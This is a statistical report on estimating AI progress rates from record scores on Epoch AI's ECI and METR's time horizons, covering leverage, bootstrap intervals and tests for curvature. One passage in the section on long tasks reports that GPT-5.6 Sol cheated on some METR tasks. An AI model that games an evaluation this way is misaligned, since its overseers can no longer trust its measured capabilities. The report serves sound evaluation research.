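A series of strict records has no data after the latest record, so a line fitted to it can't reflect a later stall. If AI progress had stopped on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set its record of 162.5, a line fitted to the 13 reasoning records years later would still rise by 14 points a year.

Publicity can make this bias worse. Analysts often update their charts after a new record, and large jumps attract more attention than small ones, so the last point in a newly updated chart is more likely than usual to lie above the trend line. If months without a record follow, they may never be charted.

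Epoch AI's September analysis is a useful exception because its table includes models released after the last record. No model released between 9 June and 13 August beat the record of 162.5. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6. Over the same 65 days, the extended trend line rose to 164.5, two points above the record.

This is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record on 13 August ran from 161.2 to 169.9, so a record just above 162.5 would have been within the expected range. A standing record also falls behind a rising trend line whenever releases pause. Ten of the twelve earlier gaps between reasoning records were shorter than 65 days, but the other two lasted 96 and 104 days.

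The simplest way to account for the quiet spell is to choose the closing date in advance and add the standing record at that date as an extra point. Doing this for 13 August lowers the slope for reasoning models from 14.2 to 13.8 points a year. The adjustment is crude because the extra point is not a new measurement. A likelihood that includes the models that fell short of the record would use more of the information. Extending the daily maximum instead can make progress look faster, as it did in the made-up series of six models.

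By October the quiet spell had ended, and the frontier was back to roughly where the old trend would have put it. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while the extended trend line rises from about 165 in early September to 167 in late October. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Lee also scores GPT-5.6 Sol about a point higher than the September table did.

### Removing the luck

One remedy is to shrink each score towards those of similar models before choosing the records. If comparable releases have an average score of A and their true scores have standard deviation τ, then

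adjusted score = A + (observed score − A) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If a model scores 162 when comparable releases average 159, and s and τ are both 1.7, the adjusted score is 160.5. If the model is poorly measured and its s is 3.4, the adjusted score is 159.6. If A, τ and s are right, the adjusted score is correct on average, even for the model with the highest score.

ECI does not currently shrink its scores. Its Bayesian method starts by treating every capability within a very wide range as equally likely, so it does not pull an unusually high score back towards the rest. An analyst who shrinks the scores has to choose A carefully. Shrinking towards a straight trend line and then testing for curvature would bias the test against finding any, because the shrinkage itself straightens the series.

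Re-testing is more direct. New runs on the same tasks remove the luck in a model's answers, and fresh tasks also remove the luck in the choice of tasks. The new score should replace the old one, because averaging a first score that was two points too high with an accurate second score leaves an error of one point. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena announced plans for a version of this. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until users had cast 2,000 new votes.

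When new tests are too expensive, an analyst can split the existing tasks in half, choose the winner on one half and score it on the other. Xu and colleagues did this 200 times for each of their 14 benchmarks. The winner's average score on the first half differed from its average on the second by 2.4 points, averaged across the benchmarks. Their correction for luck reduced the difference to 0.7. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on a whole one, so the 2.4-point difference is larger than it would be on the full set of tasks.

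The most complete check is to simulate the whole process. For ECI, an analyst would keep the real release dates, assume a straight-line frontier with a known slope, and give each model a true score at a realistic distance from that line. The analyst would then add measurement errors, pick the records by the usual rule and fit the trend, repeating these three steps several thousand times. If the true slope is 14 points a year and the fitted slopes average 14.4, selection has added 0.4 points a year. The analyst should repeat the simulation with different amounts of shared error, because the published intervals do not show how much of each model's error is shared with other models.

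## Fitting the growth rate and finding the points that decide it

The growing number of contenders adds at most about 0.6 points a year to the ECI growth rate. Including or excluding a single record can change the rate far more. Models without reasoning training have set ten records, and the slope fitted to those records rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year if an analyst leaves out the March 2023 GPT-4. An analyst can use the arithmetic behind the fitted line to see why this happens and to identify such records in advance.

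### The slope and its standard error

Let tᵢ be the release date of the i-th record in years, yᵢ its score and n the number of records, with t̄ and ȳ for the average date and score. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / S, where S = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The top line multiplies each record's distance from the average date by its distance from the average score, then adds the results. The total is positive when late records score high. S measures how widely the dates are spread, and dividing by it turns the total into points per year. A record released exactly on the average date has no effect on the slope, whatever its score. A record a year from the average date has twice the weight of one six months away.

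The standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √S, where s² = Σ eᵢ² / (n − 2)

Here eᵢ is the residual, the vertical distance between record i and the line, and s is the typical size of a residual. The divisor is n − 2 because a line fits any two points perfectly, so two records alone give no information about how far records stray from the trend.

If the records are evenly spaced over T years, S is roughly nT²/12, so the standard error is about 3.5 × s / (T√n). The table gives the exact values when s is 1.2 points.

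| Period | 6 records | 12 records | 24 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 2 years | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 4 years | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Doubling the number of records within the same period cuts the slope's standard error by about a quarter, while doubling the period with the same number of records halves it. If records keep arriving at the same pace, doubling the period also doubles the number of records, and the standard error falls by more than 60%. These figures assume that one straight line describes the whole period, so including older models makes the slope more precise only if they were on the same trend.

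### Thirteen records and ten

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis reports slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. The more detailed results below were calculated for this report from the dates and central scores in its table.

| | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Period, years | 1.74 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Spread of dates (S) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 1.07 |
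| Typical residual (s) | 1.16 | 2.03 | 0.46 |
| Slope, points a year | 14.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Standard error | 0.63 | 1.17 | 0.44 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 12.8 to 15.6 | 3.7 to 9.1 | 9.7 to 11.8 |

The intervals extend slightly more than 2 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because s is uncertain in a short series. The distance is 2.20 standard errors for 13 records and 2.31 for 10.

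The reasoning slope changes little when any one record is left out. Without the first record, o1-mini, it is 13.9. The largest changes come from leaving out GPT-5.5 Pro, which gives 13.8, and o1, which gives 14.6.

The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, the slope is outside the 95% interval calculated from all ten records, and the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope falls from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4 also nearly doubles the period the records cover, which would have made the slope more precise if GPT-4 had been on the same line as the others. It isn't, and including it more than doubles the standard error.

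The interval from 9.7 to 11.8 is probably too narrow. The nine remaining records typically lie within half a point of their line, but the intervals around their scores imply measurement errors of about two points. Records can only go up, which keeps them close to a rising line. Errors that several models share can also shift or tilt the whole series without producing any residuals.

### Leverage

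The leverage of a record is

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / S

If the i-th score rises by one point and nothing else changes, the fitted line at that date rises by hᵢ points. The leverage hᵢ depends only on the dates, so an analyst can calculate it before looking at any scores. For a straight line fitted to n scores, the leverages add up to 2, so their average is 2/n. A common rule of thumb is to look closely at any score whose leverage is more than twice the average.

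The average date of the ten non-reasoning records is 9 July 2024. GPT-4 came out 1.32 years earlier, so its leverage is 1/10 + 1.32²/3.01 = 0.68. That is more than three times the average leverage, and no other record in the series has more than 0.24.

| Record | Released | ECI | Leverage | Residual | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 0.68 | +3.2 | 10.8 |
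| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.14 | −2.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.12 | −2.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0.11 | −1.7 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 0.11 | −0.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 | 0.13 | +1.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | 0.16 | +1.0 | 6.2 |
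| Gemini 2.0 Flash, updated | February 2025 | 135.8 | 0.21 | +0.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 0.24 | +2.1 | 5.8 |

High leverage only means that a record could change the slope a lot. Whether it does also depends on its score. o1-mini has a leverage of 0.36 in the reasoning series, which is above the rule-of-thumb limit of 0.31, but it hardly affects the slope because it is only 0.7 points from the line. The exact effect of leaving out a record is

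slope without record i = b − (tᵢ − t̄) eᵢ / (S (1 − hᵢ))

For GPT-4, this gives 6.4 + (1.32 × 3.18) / (3.01 × 0.32), or about 10.8.

The factor 1 − hᵢ is there because a high-leverage record pulls the line towards itself, which makes its own residual misleadingly small. GPT-4's residual of 3.2 points is not much larger than the 2.7 for Claude 3 Opus. But a line fitted to the other nine records and extended back to March 2023 gives 116.2, ten points below GPT-4's score. Searching for the largest residuals can therefore miss the record that most affects the fit. The order of the residuals is a better warning here. GPT-4 is above the line, the next five records are below it and the last four are above it again, so a straight line describes the ten records poorly.

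### Should GPT-4 count?

The disagreement is mainly about where the series should start. An error in GPT-4's score can't explain the whole difference. Lowering the score by one point adds 0.44 points a year to the slope, so moving it from the top of its 90% interval (130.1) to the bottom (120.8) raises the slope from 4.7 to 8.8, still well short of 10.8.

Epoch AI's April report fits its curves by unweighted least squares, so well-measured and poorly measured records count equally. A simple weighting by precision would account for differences such as GPT-4's interval being twice as wide as GPT-4.5's, but it would also force the line through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. That score is fixed by definition and has no interval, so the weighting would treat it as perfectly measured.

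There are good reasons to keep GPT-4 in the fit. It was the best model of its time, and it is the only record that represents the quiet year that followed, which is part of the history of AI progress. Also, an analyst who leaves out points because they change the answer could produce almost any slope.

Epoch AI had to choose a starting point, and starting 18 days earlier would have been worse. The first model would then have been LLaMA-65B, which was nowhere near the frontier, and the slope would have risen from 6.4 to 9.8. For the September analysis, Epoch AI wanted to use the current index without its earlier extension to older models. In its analysis of GPT-4's long lead, Epoch AI explains that models from before March 2023 have especially sparse data and noisy scores.

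The case against starting at GPT-4 is that GPT-4 was an unusually large step forward. A series that starts just after a big jump leaves out the jump but includes the pause that followed, which makes the early trend look slow. Three periods of almost equal length show the problem. The scores for the first period come from Epoch AI's first acceleration analysis, and the other scores come from the September table.

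| From | To | Days | Rise in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 364 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 352 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 364 | 11.1 |

A series starting in February 2024 covers only the fast year at the end. One starting in March 2023 adds the quiet year, and one starting in March 2022 also includes the jump to GPT-4.

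Starting earlier should therefore help, and Epoch AI's April report added GPT-3.5 to the index data. Adding its score of 118.6 to the ten non-reasoning records gives a slope of 5.9, or 6.3 without GPT-4. (This mixes scores from two versions of the index, but GPT-4's score differs by only 0.4 points between them.) The slope no longer depends much on GPT-4, but it does depend on GPT-3.5, which has a leverage of 0.65 and a 90% interval 18 points wide. As GPT-3.5's score varies across that interval, the slope for all 11 records ranges from 4.9 to 9.7.

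The growth estimate from the longer series in Epoch AI's first acceleration analysis, which goes back to December 2021, depends less on any single record. The estimate for the period before April 2024 is 8.3 points a year. A separate straight line through the seven records up to that month gives 8.2, and leaving out any one of them gives between 7.1 and 9.0. GPT-4 is near the middle of that period and has a leverage of only 0.16. However, the early scores are less reliable. The first record, DeepMind's Gopher, has an interval 27 points wide, and Epoch AI advises caution with data from before 2023.

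So the right baseline depends on the question. The best estimate of how much faster reasoning models improved than other models were improving in 2024 is about 1.3 times, from the series without GPT-4. For a comparison with the general pace of progress before reasoning models, a baseline of 6 to 8 points a year is more sensible and gives a speed-up of about 1.7 to 2.2 times. Anyone reporting the 2.2 estimate should include its starting date.

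Leaving GPT-4 out of the fit barely changes the step between the non-reasoning and reasoning lines. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3. The non-reasoning line was at 132.6 with GPT-4 and 132.4 without it, which gives a step of 4.7 or 4.9 points.

### A routine for checking a slope

These checks take a few minutes on a series of this length. The first is to plot the records with their intervals, which makes the gap after GPT-4 obvious. The next is to calculate every record's leverage and refit the line without each record in turn. The last is to move the start date forward one record at a time. This can reveal problems that leaving out single records misses, because if two old models lie close to the same line, removing only one of them may barely change the fit.

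A final check is to compare the least-squares slope with one that is less sensitive to unusual points, such as the Theil–Sen slope. This is the median of the slopes between every pair of records. Ten records make 45 pairs, and GPT-4 is in only nine of them. The Theil–Sen slope for the non-reasoning series is 10.9 with GPT-4 and 11.1 without it.

That stability doesn't prove that 10.9 is right. The median gives little weight to GPT-4 because it is the only record from 2023, and it is the only one because nobody beat it that year. If that lack of further records is part of the trend, the Theil–Sen slope barely reflects it. A large gap between the two slopes is a reason to look for the records responsible, but it doesn't show whether those records belong in the series.

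The table shows the routine's results for both ECI series and for METR's time horizons. The METR column uses the 15 records and their release dates from the data published with Epoch AI's first acceleration analysis. The records run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Check | ECI, reasoning (points a year) | ECI, non-reasoning (points a year) | METR (doubling time in months) |
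|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 14.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Highest leverage | o1-mini, 0.36 | GPT-4, 0.68 | GPT-2, 0.48 |
| Any one record left out | 13.8 to 14.6 | 5.8 to 10.8 | 5.9 to 6.3 |
| Later start, at least eight records left | 13.9 to 16.7 | 10.7 to 10.8 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| Theil–Sen | 14.8 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Leaving out any single record barely changes the doubling time for METR's series. GPT-2 and GPT-3 together have 43% of the leverage, but removing either one changes the doubling time by less than a quarter of a month. The start date matters much more. The doubling time is 5.7 months if the series starts with GPT-4 and 4.6 months if it starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The later records as a group rise faster than the earlier ones, so one doubling time is a poor summary of the whole period.

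The reasoning series shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Starting the fit at GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 16.7 points a year, but this leaves only eight records over ten months, and the standard error doubles to 1.3. The 95% interval runs from 13.5 to 19.9, which includes 14.2. A later start leaves fewer records and a shorter period, so some change in the slope is normal.

The newest record needs as much scrutiny as the oldest because it is also at an end of the series. Adding GPT-6 Astra with the score of 166 that Lee reports would give it a leverage of about 0.3. The reasoning slope would then be between 13.8 and 14.4, depending on whether the model's release date is in early September or late October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since led the index, and Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real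 work?* Anyone who extends the series should take all the scores from the same version of the index, because a small shift in the scores at either end has a disproportionate effect on the slope.

A published growth rate should come with the range from these checks as well as its standard error. For reasoning models, the rate is about 14 points a year, with a range of 14 to 17. For non-reasoning models, it is 6 points a year with GPT-4 and 11 without it. Averaging 6 and 11 would give 8.5, which doesn't describe the non-reasoning series with or without GPT-4.

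## Building a confidence interval from a dozen records

The 95% interval for the reasoning slope, 12.8 to 15.6 points a year, comes only from how far the 13 records lie from their line. A full interval would have to cover six kinds of uncertainty:

- measurement error in each model's score
- scatter of the true scores around the line
- errors that all the models share because they took the same tests
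- the choice of tasks, since another sensible set would give other scores
- the choice of frontier points
- the form of the curve, including the assumption that it is straight

Shared errors are easy to misjudge. If all of a suite's tasks are a little too easy, every time horizon comes out too long by about the same factor, and the slope doesn't change. If only the long tasks are too easy, the horizons of recent models come out too long but those of old models don't. The fitted slope is then too steep, and the error can't be seen in the residuals.

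### METR's bootstrap

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. To put an interval on the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues resampled the suite at three levels. One round works like this:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real suite.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from the models' attempts at it.
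4. Refit each model's success curve, which gives a new set of horizons.
5. Fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons and record the doubling time.

They ran 10,000 rounds. The central estimate was 207 days, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 166 to 240.

The bootstrap draws task families first because tasks within a family resemble each other. Drawing individual tasks would treat 20 variants of one problem as 20 independent pieces of evidence. The choice of attempts matters less than the choice of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Rerunning those tasks would add almost no information, but replacing them with other tasks could change the estimated horizon a lot.

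The procedure accounts for measurement error and the choice of tasks. It also accounts for errors shared across models, provided that every model gets the same resampled tasks in each round. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes the resampling as independent for each model. Independent resampling is fine for estimating one model's horizon, but using those draws to estimate a slope would lose the correlation between the models' errors.

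Kwa and colleagues argue that the slope is more certain than any single horizon because the errors are highly correlated. This is true of errors that move all the horizons together, but errors that tilt the trend make the slope less certain. The published intervals in Time Horizon 1.1 imply that a typical horizon has a standard error of about a third on the natural-log scale. If those errors were independent, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 would be about 115 to 150 days. METR's own interval is wider, at 107 to 161 days, so shared errors appear to make this slope less certain.

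The interval from 166 to 240 days leaves out the scatter of models around the trend, because every round of the bootstrap uses the same models. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models, but in a separate sensitivity analysis of their forecasts. The bootstrap also repeats any mistake in the fitting. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Every resample had used the same penalty, so the error didn't show in the width of the intervals.

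### The same trend on a revised set of tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 provides a rare check on these intervals, because METR estimated the same trend again after changing the tasks. METR reported these doubling times in January 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Period | Time Horizon 1, days | Time Horizon 1.1, days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 [162, 223] | 197, using the old estimates for models from before 2023 |
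| Since 2023 | 165 [129, 211] | 131 [107, 161] |
| Since 2024 | 109, no interval | 89, no interval |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, so the growth rate rose by 26%. This was a tilting error of the kind described above. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

The new figure of 131 days is barely inside the old interval. METR points out that the old interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the old one, 53 of them with some revision. The set of models also changed a little. If replacing a third of the tasks can move the estimate almost to the edge of the interval, the interval was probably too narrow.

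METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Resampling the old tasks can't reproduce that difference, because it only draws from the same pool.

The figures since 2024 suggest the fastest growth but have no confidence intervals. Records since the start of 2024 cover at most 1.9 years, compared with 2.7 years for those since March 2023. The shorter span alone should widen the interval for the growth rate by about 40%. Applying this to the 89-day estimate gives a rough interval of 74 to 110 days. The true interval should be wider still, since there are also fewer records.

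### Too few long tasks

The intervals are widest for the newest models, which matter most for claims about recent progress. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans 2.1 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the 131-day pace. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months. According to the same article, David Rein of METR stressed that this measurement is extremely noisy.

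The cause is a shortage of tasks that these models fail. A horizon is well determined when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. When a model solves nearly every task, the upper part of its curve depends on a few failures, and a resample that omits some of them can produce an enormous horizon. This is also why the intervals extend further upwards than downwards. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take people 16 hours or longer.

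Some uncertainty about the top models comes from the choice of scoring rule, which resampling can't resolve. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and the highest is more than four doublings above the lowest.

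In its March review, METR estimated several other effects that the bootstrap leaves out. Replacing the success curve with a reasonable alternative lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Using only the private tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a few public ones.

The human completion times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.6. The extrapolation is shaky, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

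These adjustments mostly lower the horizons of the newest models, so they would also flatten the trend. If the horizons of the last three of eleven evenly spaced records should all be 35% lower, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time from 131 to about 144 days. The corrected figure is well inside METR's interval, which supports its view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. But corrections that always go in the same direction indicate a bias, which a wide interval around the wrong estimate describes poorly.

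METR (2026) also published a note in which one of the original study's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. This is partly because the success curve uses data from tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* re-estimated the horizons using only tasks of similar length and found a similar overall trend but somewhat wider intervals.

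### Epoch AI's 500 versions of the index

ECI has shared errors by construction. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the scores jointly, so a model's score can shift when new results for other models arrive. The September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI deals with this by refitting the whole index 500 times on resampled data. Each version gives every model a slightly different score. The rest of the method has three steps:

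1. In each version, fit a straight line to the records and keep its intercept a, its slope b and its typical residual s.
2. At any date t, centre a Student-t distribution on the line, with s as its width. This is a bell curve with heavier tails, which allow for the fact that a dozen records give only a rough idea of s.
3. Average the 500 distributions and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the result.

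In symbols, the chance that the next record scores at most y is

average over the 500 versions of F((y − a − bt) / s)

where F is the cumulative Student-t distribution. Its degrees of freedom, the number of records minus two, can differ between versions. This implies that Epoch AI picks the records afresh in each version, so the method also covers some of the luck in which models become records.

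The result is a 90% prediction interval for the next record. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate uses only the first step. It is the range containing the middle 90% of the 500 slopes, and it includes no scatter. If every score were known exactly, all 500 slopes would be identical and the interval would have zero width, even though a different set of releases could have produced a different slope.

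The two intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. With enough records, an analyst could estimate the growth rate very precisely and still not know whether the next model will score two points above the line or two below it. Three 90% intervals for 1 January 2027, all based on the September data, show the difference. The first two use only the scatter of the 13 central scores.

| What the interval is for | Range, ECI points | Width |
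|---|---|---|
| The line, from scatter alone | 168.4 to 171.5 | 3.2 |
| The next record, from scatter alone | 167.3 to 172.6 | 5.2 |
| The next record, Epoch AI's method | 166.2 to 176.4 | 10.1 |

Epoch AI's interval is almost twice as wide as the second one because it includes the errors in the index. However, it leaves out the uncertainty that scatter causes in each version's line. Including this would widen the interval for January by at most a tenth.

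In the first new test of the interval, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, just below the upper limit of the September interval for that week, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported the score in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 and described it as above the trend. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, a date given in its *Our latest work*. Even a perfect 90% interval would have one record in twenty above it.

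The prediction interval is narrowest in June 2025 and widens faster in both directions the more the 500 slopes differ, so the rate of widening gives a rough estimate of how much they vary. The resulting 90% interval for the growth rate is about 12.4 to 17.4 points a year for reasoning models and about 3.5 to 8.5 for non-reasoning models. Scatter alone gives 13.1 to 15.3 for reasoning models, so errors in the index matter more here than scatter does.

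The middle of the prediction interval rises by 14.9 points a year, while the line through the central scores rises by 14.2. One likely reason is the winner's curse. The central scores of the records already contain some luck, each refit adds more, and picking the highest scores again favours the models that got lucky. Measurement errors are larger for the 2026 records than for the 2025 ones, so this selection would inflate the later scores more and steepen the line. If so, luck has probably also steepened the original line, and the true rate is more likely to be below 14.2 than the percentile interval suggests.

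The ratio of two growth rates can be more precise than either rate. Every version of the index keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 exactly 20 points apart. If the data exaggerate the true gap between those two models, the index shrinks every other difference too much. Both growth rates then come out too low by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. An analyst should calculate the ratio within each of the 500 versions and take percentiles of the ratios. Combining two separately published intervals would ignore the error that the rates share.

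The next table compares what METR's and Epoch AI's intervals for the growth rate cover with what the ordinary interval from the residuals covers.

| Source of uncertainty | METR's bootstrap | Epoch AI's refits | Interval from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | yes | yes | only the part that differs between models |
| Scatter | no | no | yes |
| Shared errors | yes, if all models get the same tasks | yes | no |
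| Choice of tasks | within the existing pool | within the existing benchmarks | no |
| Choice of frontier points | no | luck, but not the selection rule | no |
| Form of the curve | no | no | no |

### Why resampling the records works badly

An obvious way to add scatter is to resample the records. This usually works well with thousands of data points but can fail badly with ten.

On average, a resample contains about 63% of the distinct points in a long series, or 65% in a series of ten. In the non-reasoning series, the slope depends mostly on how many times the resample includes the March 2023 GPT-4. The 35% of resamples that omit it have slopes clustered around 10.8 points a year. The 39% that include it once cluster around 6.4, and the 26% that include it more than once typically have slopes of 5.6 or lower. The middle 90% of the slopes runs from about 5 to 11, with very few near 8, the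 middle of that range. The interval therefore mostly reflects how often this one model is left out, rather than the size of a typical error.

Resampling all the models and then picking the records from each resample is worse. A resample can never contain a higher score than the original data, but it can easily lose the highest one. It can also lose the first record, GPT-4. The next model in Epoch AI's September table is Cerebras-GPT-13B, which scored 82. A resample without GPT-4 would typically start with a small model like that one, about 40 points too low, which would make the fitted growth rate far too high.

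Percentile intervals also tend to be too narrow in short series, even without an influential record. A simple bootstrap effectively divides the squared residuals by n instead of n − 2, so it understates the scatter. It also doesn't account for the uncertainty in its estimate of the scatter, whereas the usual interval does so by extending further than 1.96 standard errors. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval from resampled residuals would contain the true slope if the scatter were normally distributed.

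| Records | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 6 | 82% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 13 | 90% |
| 25 | 93% |

With ten records, the interval would miss the true slope 12% of the time instead of 5%.

### Alternatives on the same records

Several other methods keep the dates fixed or avoid random resampling altogether.

The standard t interval multiplies the slope's standard error, calculated from the residuals, by a value from the Student-t distribution. The residual bootstrap keeps the fitted line and the release dates, but gives each date a residual drawn at random from the whole series. The wild bootstrap keeps each residual with its own record and flips the residuals' signs at random, so it still works if some records are much noisier than others. An adjusted version first divides each residual by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage, to undo the record's pull on the line. The jackknife leaves out one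 record at a time and calculates a standard error from the changes in the slope.

| Standard error of the slope, points a year | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Formula behind the t interval | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Residual bootstrap | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Wild bootstrap | 0.56 | 1.53 |
| Wild bootstrap, adjusted for leverage | 0.72 | 4.43 |
| Jackknife | 0.69 | 4.12 |

For the reasoning series the choice hardly matters, and the t interval is a sensible default because it corrects for the small sample. It assumes that the residuals are independent, which seems reasonable here because the correlation between neighbouring residuals is only 0.03.

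For the non-reasoning series, the largest standard error is more than four times the smallest. The residual bootstrap gives a small error because it assumes that GPT-4 has the same scatter as every other record. The jackknife and the adjusted wild bootstrap give a large error because they treat GPT-4's distance from the other nine records as evidence of how much a record from 2023 might vary. We can't tell from the data which is right, because there is only one record from 2023. When the standard errors differ this much, it is useful to report the slope both with and without the influential record.

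A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. With the usual uninformative prior for a straight line, the 95% range for the reasoning slope is 12.8 to 15.6, exactly the same as the t interval. A vague prior on the slope changes little. For example, if an analyst expected about 10 points a year, give or take 5, the estimate would fall from 14.2 to 14.1. The prior on the scatter matters more, because a dozen residuals are too few to estimate the scatter well. An analyst who assumes the scatter is small will get a narrow interval because of that assumption alone.

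The main advantage of a Bayesian model is that it can analyze the test results, the models' capabilities and the trend together, with measurement error and scatter as separate quantities. Kwa and colleagues note that their analysis loses information by estimating task difficulty, horizons and trend in separate stages. HiBayES, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies this kind of layered Bayesian model to evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. ECI has also been Bayesian since November, and Barry says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

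Such a model still depends on easily overlooked details, such as how perfect scores are handled (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The S-shaped curve behind the index never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability, and an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99% puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 33 points above. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

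### A recipe

The following procedure accounts for the first four sources of uncertainty, as far as the existing tests allow, and for the role of chance in which models set records. It needs the underlying test results, not just the published scores.

1. Choose the rule for records, the start date and the closing date before fitting anything.
2. Create at least 1,000 versions of the scores by resampling the tests. Draw whole families or benchmarks first, and use the same draw for every model.
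3. In each version, pick the records again and fit a line.
4. Add scatter to each slope by drawing a random number from a Student-t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and multiplying it by that line's standard error.
5. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results for a 90% interval. To compare two periods, calculate the ratio of their slopes within each version and take the percentiles of that.
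6. Repeat the analysis with other start dates, selection rules and curves, and report the range of estimates separately.

Step 4 counts some measurement error twice, because that error contributes to both the residuals and the differences between versions. The interval will therefore be a little too wide, which is safer than too narrow with so few records.

Combining the approximate spread of Epoch AI's slopes with the scatter gives 90% intervals of about 12 to 17.5 points a year for reasoning models and 3 to 9.5 for non-reasoning models. These intervals don't overlap, but leaving out GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope to 10.8, which is outside its interval, so step 6 is essential.

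A published growth rate should come with:

- the number of records and the dates of the first and last
- the rule for choosing them, and the version of the scores
- the level of the interval, and whether it is for the growth rate or the next record
- which of the six sources of uncertainty it covers
- the record with the highest leverage, and the slope without it
- the range of slopes across reasonable start dates and, where possible, different sets of tasks

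## Testing whether progress is curving upward

The slope of 14 points a year for the reasoning models is an average, so if their pace was rising, the current rate is higher. The simplest check is to fit a curve whose growth rate can change, y = a + bt + ct², and see whether c is clearly above zero. With a dozen records it usually won't be, even if progress is speeding up.

### Why curvature is harder to estimate than slope

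Suppose a series has n evenly spaced records over T years, with time t measured from the middle of that period. The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, so it changes by 2cT between the start and the end.

The standard error of the slope is s / √S, and S is about nT²/12 for many evenly spaced records. The standard error of c has the same form, but S gives way to the spread of t² around its own average, T²/12:

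Σ (t² − T²/12)² ≈ nT⁴/180

Multiplying the standard error of c by 2T gives the standard error of the change in slope:

SE of the slope ≈ √12 × s / (T√n)

SE of the change in slope ≈ 2√180 × s / (T√n)

ratio = 2√(180/12) = √60 ≈ 7.7

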